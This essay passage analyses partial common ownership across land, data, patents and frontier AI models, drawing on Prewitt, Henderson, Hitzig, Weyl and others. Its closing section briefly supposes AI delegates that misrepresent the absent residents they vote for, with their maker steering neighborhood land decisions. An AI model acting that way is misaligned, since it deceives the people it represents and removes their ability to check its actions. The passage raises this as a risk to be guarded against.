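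RadicalxChange lists several smaller blockchain trials, including Wildcards, whose token holders fund animal conservation. Much less has been reported on physical land. The notes to the podcast panel describe a project by CityDAO, a blockchain group, as the first physical-world experiment with PCO, but give no results. RadicalxChange says that cities and community land organizations are exploring licenses for storefronts and permits, and that "real-world pilots remain limited". None of the reported results shows whether a PCO auction transfers a physical asset to someone who will use it better or pays a neighborhood a useful income.

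### Who decides how someone lives

Geo Web's right to refuse a bid bears on an objection from the law professor Hanoch Dagan, who reviewed *Radical Markets* in 2019. According to Hitzig and Weyl's summary in *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, Dagan thinks the book ultimately judges institutions by how well they satisfy people's preferences, when their purpose should be autonomy, people's power to direct their own lives. He could accept a self-assessed tax on some kinds of property, but argued that applying it to people's homes would limit choice and autonomy.

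If a woman has planned her career and her children's schooling around a house, and a stranger buys it at the price she declared, she may be no worse off by any economic measure. But she no longer controls that part of her life, and even while she kept the house, her plans depended on nobody else wanting it enough to pay that price. A low fee would largely resolve Fennell's complaint that attached owners pay more to stay, but not Dagan's, because he objects to someone else deciding whether an owner stays.

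Hitzig and Weyl reply that other people's freedom counts too. The owner loses a little, because she must pay a premium for complete security, but every potential buyer gains access to a house she could otherwise have kept them out of, and everyone shares the revenue. They add that such a tax on feudal estates would clearly have increased freedom by giving landless serfs a chance to buy. The feudal example is persuasive because the lords held far more land than they needed to live on. It applies less well to a family with one house, and the freedom to bid for that house is worth little to anyone who can't afford it.

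They also reject the ideal of autonomy as separateness from other people, which they associate chiefly with the French writer Gaspard Koenig, who admires surfers and people living alone in the woods. They think people become individuals by combining communities in unusual ways. One of their examples is the gay nephew of a former chief rabbi of Israel, who leads a "God-optional" congregation supported largely by artists. His life would make little sense apart from the traditions he draws on.

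This doesn't answer Dagan, and Hitzig and Weyl don't accuse him of holding the island view. If communities make people who they are, losing a home in an auction does more damage, because the loser may leave behind a congregation, a school and friends. The argument does support giving communities a residual, and Hitzig and Weyl admit that *Radical Markets* divided the tax revenue in a "relatively arbitrary" way that fits real communities poorly.

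Prewitt's fixed terms and his exemption for existing homes remove much of Dagan's objection. It still applies to housing that a land trust puts under PCO, especially if the residents can't afford to live anywhere else, because then their consent to the auction means little. A right of refusal like Geo Web's would help only those with savings, since a family facing a $300,000 bid would have to pay $30,000 to stay.

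### What outsiders have to know

The American law professors Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith are concerned with people who never agreed to an unusual property arrangement but still have to deal with it. Two people can put almost anything in a contract, but property law recognizes only a short list of forms, a principle that lawyers call the *numerus clausus*, or "closed number". In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), Merrill and Smith defend this principle with the example of a watch. Suppose an owner could sell the right to use the watch on Mondays only, as a property right that binds everybody. The buyer would know about the arrangement, but once such rights existed, anyone buying any watch would have to check whether somebody else had the right to use it on Mondays. Most of this checking would fall on other people, so the person who created the right would have little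 reason to avoid causing it. Merrill and Smith want the list that best balances this burden on outsiders against the good reasons people sometimes have for unusual arrangements, which isn't necessarily the shortest possible list.

A PCO license to a sculpture is a lot like the Monday watch. A buyer or lender would need to know when the license expires, what happens to the money at the next auction, and whether the community has approved the buyer as a steward. A museum that wanted to borrow the sculpture would need to know whose permission to ask. With land, the people who hold the residual could change every time somebody moved house. Prewitt and Henderson admit that PCO adds "a new set of dials", but they doubt it is much more complex than the ownership structures people already use. Standard forms, however, spare outsiders from learning most of that existing complexity. The trials show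 how far the rules can vary even among projects that all call themselves partial common ownership:

| Project | Who or what sets the price | What a departing holder receives | What it costs to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairclouds | The project's partners | Half the next price, in credits | Half the new price |
| pco.art | An auction | The next steward's payment, less the fee | The fee, if no one else wins |
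| Geo Web | The current holder | The price they declared | 10% of a bid they refuse |

RadicalxChange's license templates and the blockchain registries it suggests could reduce the problem. A lender could look up who holds the license in a public registry, but would still have to read the terms unless most communities adopted the same ones. Templates also become less useful as communities tailor their rules more closely to local values, which Prewitt and Henderson hope they will do.

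Prewitt's better answer is that PCO need not be a new form of property. On the podcast panel, he said that people could write its terms into a contract between an owner and a licensee. The city would keep ordinary title to the storefront, so a lender searching the land records would find a familiar kind of owner. Merrill and Smith accept that contracts can be as unusual as the parties like. But a contract with Ana can't make the residual permanent. Once her license ended, a council short of cash could sell the building and the community's claim with it. Preventing that requires something that binds future councils, and a trust is an existing legal form that can do this. Outsiders would have little new to learn if a land trust held title permanently and issued much the same license for every plot. They would have far more to learn if each plot had its own rules and a changing group of neighbors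 as its residual holders.

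## Data, intellectual property and AI models

Only one business can use Ana's storefront at a time, so PCO uses an auction to decide who gets it. Information works differently because people can copy it. Battelle Media's *Data Is Non Rivalrous. Why Have We Enclosed It?* (2026) explains that a ton of coal can power one factory or another but not both, whereas two factories can use the same database at once. Economists call goods like coal and storefronts rival, and goods like databases nonrival.

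Suppose three companies value access to a hospital's medical scans at $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000. If the hospital auctions an exclusive license, the scans produce $100,000 of value. If all three companies can use them, the scans produce $190,000, and the extra copies cost almost nothing. The same auction would allocate a storefront well, but it wastes nearly half the value of the scans.

Some uses of information do conflict. The legal scholar Stern (2024) argues that calling information nonrival often relies on unproven assumptions about what people want. A patient may not want an insurer to see her scan, even though the insurer's copy leaves hers intact. Such conflicts are a reason to let someone control access, but not to give that control to the highest bidder.

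### Licenses to query, train and invent

Prewitt and Henderson devote one sentence of their 2024 essay to data. They suggest that owners of data and intellectual property could pool what they have and use PCO licenses to manage permission to query the pool or train AI models on it. They don't say whether a license would be exclusive. One way to avoid the waste would be to auction the job of running the pool, which only one organization can do at a time, and let the winner admit as many users as it liked. But the winner would have a monopoly until the next auction. If it had to charge everyone the same price for the scans, it would earn the most at $60,000, and the third company would still go without them.

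Querying suits a temporary license better than training does. When its license ends, a company that queried a data pool loses access and keeps only the answers it received, but a company that trained a model on the pool keeps what the model learned. *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient*, which the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined lists under Prewitt's name, explains why training is hard to reverse. Training requires a full copy of the material and blends millions of sources into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Nobody can reliably trace one source's contribution afterwards or remove it without risking damage to the model. A two-year license to train is therefore close to a permanent sale, because the previous steward would still have what its model learned after the next one bought the license.

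Prewitt and Henderson point out that the telephone needed the telegraph and the microphone, but a patent rewards only the final inventor and lets that person stop others from building on the idea. They think a 20-year term is too long for some inventions and too short for others. They would consider giving part of the monopoly to earlier inventors, or to communities that contributed to the invention or might suffer from it. They also suggest separating the right to decide how people use an invention from the right to profit from it.

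That separation resembles PCO's split between license and residual, but Prewitt objects to the permanence of land ownership, and patents already expire. After that, anyone may use the invention for free. If a PCO patent were re-auctioned forever, the public would be worse off than it is now, and Prewitt and Henderson don't say when the auctions would stop. Sharing the reward with earlier inventors also requires someone to decide how much each contributed, such as how much of the telephone's value came from the microphone.

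### From auctions to collective control

Most of Prewitt's work on data proposes collective bargaining instead of auctions. In *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an essay for Noema Magazine, he argued for data coalitions, organizations that bargain for their members over the use of their data. Noema's editor, Gardels, summarizes the reasoning in *Governing Our Data*: the value of data comes mainly from patterns across many people, so control over it has to be collective too.

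Economists have made a similar argument. Autor (2026), reviewing work by Maximilian Kasy, writes that a person who withholds her data hardly changes what a model can learn, even about her, because other people's data predict her behavior almost as well. If everyone owned their data and could sell it, each seller would have almost no bargaining power. A coalition might have some, but only if companies couldn't get the same data elsewhere. At a discussion of privacy technology, Prewitt said regulation must put coalitions "at the top of the data funnel", so that companies would have to go through them (RadicalxChange's *The maturation of privacy enhancing technologies*).

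By early 2025 Prewitt was less hopeful about governments. *Open Maxis and New Frictionists* (Prewitt, 2025) starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Investors underfund new ideas because others can copy them, yet copying is what makes ideas so valuable to society. Prewitt finds fault with three remedies. State funding concentrates power, intellectual property keeps useful ideas out of use for decades, and open source leaves many contributors unpaid while others get rich from their work. He wants new ways for people to control how their information is used, but doubts that states are "up to that task", so he looks to technology as well as law.

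OpenMined's *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?*, also listed under his name, describes the technology he has in mind. Newspapers, hospitals and individuals would keep their information in private repositories and release only selected insights from it. A newspaper might share the evidence behind an article but not the article itself, and a hospital might share inferences from its scans but not the scans. The essay on blocking and licensing describes a closely related system, attribution-based control, in which an AI system sends each question to the publisher's server and the publisher can set a price, require a citation or refuse. OpenMined is testing its version, the Syft Protocol, with news publishers, book publishers and academic institutions.

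This would make temporary licenses to data more practical, since a publisher could end someone's access. But it would not stop a developer from saving the answers and training on them. The essay on network-sourced AI also leaves open how a system could use information while guaranteeing that nobody can reconstruct it.

Neither OpenMined essay uses PCO, though both share its premise that value comes from many contributors. Unlike PCO, they would let whoever holds a repository control it indefinitely. A large publisher could keep its archive forever, with no auction and no residual for the people it wrote about.

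### Data Rights Associations

The August 2026 policy brief *Toward Associational Data Rights* returns to legislation. Prewitt wrote it with Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, Lacey Strahm of OpenMined and the law professor Salomé Viljoen. According to a note, not every author endorses every argument, so any given point in the brief may not be Prewitt's own view.

Cochrane and colleagues start by claiming that people and companies produce nearly all data jointly. A chatbot conversation needs both a user and a chatbot, and data about one person often reveals something about others. If Joe sends his DNA to a testing company, the company learns about his relatives' risk of diabetes, and an insurer that obtained the data could charge them more, although they never consented. Joe's consent can't protect them, and a regulator can't foresee every use of data or write one rule that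 suits communities with different values.

The brief identifies three interests that people have in their data. Privacy means being able to limit what companies collect and reveal. Control means having a say in what companies do with the data, such as whether they train an AI companion on it. Fair value means sharing in the profits.

To protect these interests, people could join nonprofit Data Rights Associations certified by a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission. Households, churches, unions and small businesses could also join. Members could belong to several associations and leave any of them, but they would generally have only one set of negotiated terms for each product. The associations would owe members duties of care, loyalty and disclosure, and members could sue over breaches.

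An association could require a company to negotiate if, for example, 25,000 of its members used the company's service or its members brought the company about $1 million a year in revenue. Evidence of serious, sustained harm to a community could also be enough. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer, and an arbitration panel would choose one. Both sides would have reason to be moderate, because an extreme offer would probably lose. The associations could also stop companies from using members' data without negotiated permission and could require independent checks. For instance, if a family association won a ban on training AI companions on members' conversations, it could use technical audits to check the company's compliance without seeing the conversations.

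Companies would have to offer some negotiated terms to everyone, such as a ban on selling data to brokers, though payments could go to members only. The shared terms would protect people who never join but give them less reason to join, since they would get much of the privacy without paying dues. Trade unions have the same problem when their agreements cover nonmembers.

The number of associations could also become unmanageable. A service with 100 million users could in theory face 4,000 associations of 25,000 members each. Under the brief's proposal, they could combine into a limited number of bargaining groups, with rules to stop the largest from dominating. Associations may also conflict over jointly produced data. If three people in a family photo belong to three different associations, one may permit a use that another forbids. An association whose members were harmed could seek damages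 or a court order against the one that gave permission. Cochrane and colleagues expect this to encourage coalitions, but it could equally make associations afraid to permit anything, leaving useful data as idle as the city lot that Prewitt complains about.

Like PCO, the proposal is based on the idea that people who help create an asset's value should receive income from it and help govern it. But it has no auction or declared price, and its main text never mentions PCO. In PCO's terms, the associations would hold something like a residual, while companies would keep the data and models indefinitely, subject to the negotiated terms.

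### The case for open information

Critics of these controls think information should circulate more freely. Boing Boing (2018) argued that exclusive rights make sense for physical things but not for digital ones, and proposed replacing patents and copyrights with a right to payment. Anyone could use a work and its creator would still earn money, much as Spotify subscribers pay a fixed fee for a whole library. This would avoid the waste in the hospital example, although someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

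The technology writer Molly White warns that creators who respond to AI with paywalls and stricter licenses may destroy the commons they set out to build. Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that restricting access to public information would disadvantage startups and concentrate AI markets further. The paper was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI startups. Perault's argument is plausible because a large developer can afford licenses that a startup can't, and it already has the copies it made before anyone charged for them.

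OpenMined agrees that ordinary licensing favors the strong. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million, and OpenMined argues that each such deal improves the buyer's model and so strengthens the buyer's position against the next publisher. It proposes charging for each query instead, which would let a startup pay only for what it used, though one that needed millions of queries could still face a large bill.

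Prewitt accepts part of the case for openness and would push works from before 2000 toward the public domain, as far as the law permits. For newer work, he predicts that people will stop producing knowledge if AI companies take most of its value, but he offers no figures on how much less they would produce. The evidence that publishers are closing access is better. According to OpenMined, about 80% of major news publishers block AI crawlers, even though a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that blocking reduces publishers' traffic by 23%. If owners would otherwise allow no access, controlled access could make more information available. In *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, OpenMined estimates that a million times more data exists than AI developers can use now. It attributes this gap to data owners, most of whom refuse all uses because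 they can't choose which ones to support.

### A frontier model as a PCO asset

RadicalxChange's 2026 essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* applies PCO to AI models themselves. It has no byline, so its arguments can't be attributed to Prewitt. It grew out of a RadicalxChange salon, probably the June event on the same subjects that *AI's Grand Bargain* (Erichsen, Prewitt and Henderson, 2026) announced.

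The plan applies Posner and Weyl's self-assessed tax to whatever model a company currently runs above a certain level of capability. It leaves out the fixed terms that Prewitt added. If the company declares a price of $10 billion and the fee is 5% a year, it pays $500 million a year to a public fund and must sell the model at that price to any entitled buyer who wants it.

RadicalxChange then separates ownership from operation. A public trust would own the model permanently and never sell it. A company that had passed a safety review could hold the license to develop and deploy the model, and a more capable operator could take over the license by paying the price the current operator had declared. The trust would protect the public's claim, while the threat of a purchase would discourage an operator from underusing the model. RadicalxChange suggests starting with AI programs that governments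 are already funding, particularly in countries that don't want to depend on American or Chinese technology. Starting there would also avoid having to take models from private companies.

Copying makes the forced transfer much less effective. Ana has to leave the shop when she sells her storefront license, but an AI company that sold its license could keep a copy of the weights, and it would be hard to prove that it had deleted every copy. The trust could keep the weights on its own computers and give operators only controlled access, but then it would need expensive hardware and strong security. It could also license several operators at once. If five companies can run the same model, giving one of them an exclusive license creates the monopoly that PCO is supposed to prevent. An exclusive license makes more sense if safety requires few operators, or if no company would pay to improve a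 model that its rivals could use too.

Few organizations can run a frontier model, so the threat of a forced purchase may be weak. RadicalxChange replies that owners will set honest prices if even one buyer credibly threatens to buy, and that this buyer could be the government. Its example is Taiwan's land tax, under which owners did not report honest prices while the government bought no land. RadicalxChange requires the public buyer to be "properly funded to act". For frontier models, the government would have to be ready to spend billions of dollars at short notice, perhaps repeatedly.

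Models also lose value quickly. Suppose an operator declares $10 billion in January for a model that will be worth only $6 billion by July. By then, nobody will pay the declared price. More frequent declarations would help, but if the safety review of a new operator took six months, someone who agreed to buy the model in January would still pay $10 billion for a model worth $6 billion when the review ended. Applying the fee to whatever model a company currently runs protects the public fund's income, because each new model brings a new fee. But a company that loses one model keeps the researchers, chips and data it needs to build the next. If power over AI compounds, as Prewitt fears, it probably does so more through those assets than through any single model.

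RadicalxChange says "one of the best arguments against applying PCO to frontier AI" is that the highest bidder is whoever can extract the most revenue from the model, which may be what the public wants to prevent. A company that made its chatbot more addictive could afford to outbid one that didn't. RadicalxChange answers that democratic institutions would decide which uses to permit, and the market would choose only among operators who respected those limits. This leaves most of the work to regulators, even though Prewitt and Henderson wanted an alternative to state control because of regulators' workload.

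Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a simpler scheme, a one-time tax paid in stock that would give a public fund half the equity of the largest American AI developers. It requires no declared prices or transfers of models. According to Jacobin (2026), the political economist Cecilia Rikap objects that owning AI companies is not the same as controlling them. She adds that American nationalization would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also powers the models. A national PCO trust would create the same problem for people in other countries. Its governing powers might give it more control than a passive shareholder has, but participants in the RadicalxChange salon worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

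### Paying the people who supply the data

RadicalxChange's other proposal is data equity, which would give people a stake in the AI models trained on their work. Its precedent is a 2021 internal memo from the AI company Anthropic, which became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, in which people who supplied data would hold equity in proportion to their contribution. It called the result "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age".

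RadicalxChange has given two accounts of who wrote the memo. *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, its March 2026 announcement, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the author. The later essay says that the author is unknown and that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. Either way, the memo shows that people at a leading AI company took the idea seriously, but not that the company adopted it. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has publicly proposed it.

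RadicalxChange attributes this to competition, since a company that paid for data would have higher costs than rivals that took it for free. Antitrust law also discourages creators from bargaining together. RadicalxChange therefore wants a narrow antitrust exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly and go to binding arbitration if talks stalled. Creators could use such an exemption without PCO. American farmers have had a similar exemption since the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, and the Trump administration's legislative framework for AI now recommends one for rights holders.

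Someone would still have to divide the money. One standard method, the Shapley value, pays each contributor the average value their contribution adds across every possible order of combining the contributions. With ten sources of data, an exact calculation requires testing models trained on 1,023 combinations, and with millions of authors an exact calculation is impossible. AI companies argue that pricing data would therefore cost more than the data is worth.

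RadicalxChange replies with a paper in which Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez argue that rough estimates are enough. Scaling laws, the measured relationship between the amount of data and a model's performance, indicate data's total contribution, and the mixture of sources used in training indicates how to divide it. If the contributors' share were $1 billion and books made up 10% of the mixture, authors would get $100 million, or $100 each if a million of them shared it equally.

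This could be good enough for groups, but it doesn't identify which authors made the model better. Influence functions are the obvious tool for that, since they are meant to trace a model's output back to its training examples, but OpenMined describes them as unstable and unreliable in large models. An association could divide the money by its own rules, as musicians' royalty societies do, although the payments would then be a weaker guide to which works are worth producing. The company also chooses the mixture, so contributors would need an auditor to confirm it. Equity in a single model might be worth little after a year or two, even if later models learned from the same books.

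### AI as an administrator

Prewitt and Henderson also want to use AI to run PCO. It could predict the turnover rates used to set fees and help decide who belongs among an asset's residual holders. Residents could give AI delegates general instructions and let them negotiate over permitted uses, eligible bidders and fees, so nobody would have to attend every meeting.

Turnover is hard to predict because the fee changes it. In the earlier example, a steward values her asset at $60. With no fee, she declares $80 and has a 20% chance of selling. An AI that had learned from such sales would recommend a 20% fee, but at that fee she would declare $70 and her chance of selling would rise to 30%. She declares her true value only when the fee is 40%. The AI would approach that fee if it kept revising the fee to match the latest turnover and nothing else changed. Stewards might also learn to influence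 its predictions by timing their sales.

A more serious risk is that a resident who relies on a delegate so she doesn't have to pay attention is unlikely to notice when it misrepresents her. If most of a neighborhood used delegates from the same company, that company could influence decisions about the neighborhood's land, including land it wanted for itself. Prewitt warns about this kind of dependence in the 2026 brief he co-wrote, arguing that handing human decisions to AI gives technology companies immense power.

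Prewitt and Henderson reply to such worries that AI will spread through the economy whatever happens to property. Under conventional ownership, they argue, the people who are best at using AI will accumulate more wealth and power, whereas under PCO it could help share the gains. That is a reason to find good uses for AI, but it doesn't show that an AI delegate would represent anyone faithfully. A community can check a turnover forecast against the next few auctions, but it has no comparable way to check whether a delegate voted as an absent resident would have wanted. It could therefore let AI recommend the fee and leave the voting to people.
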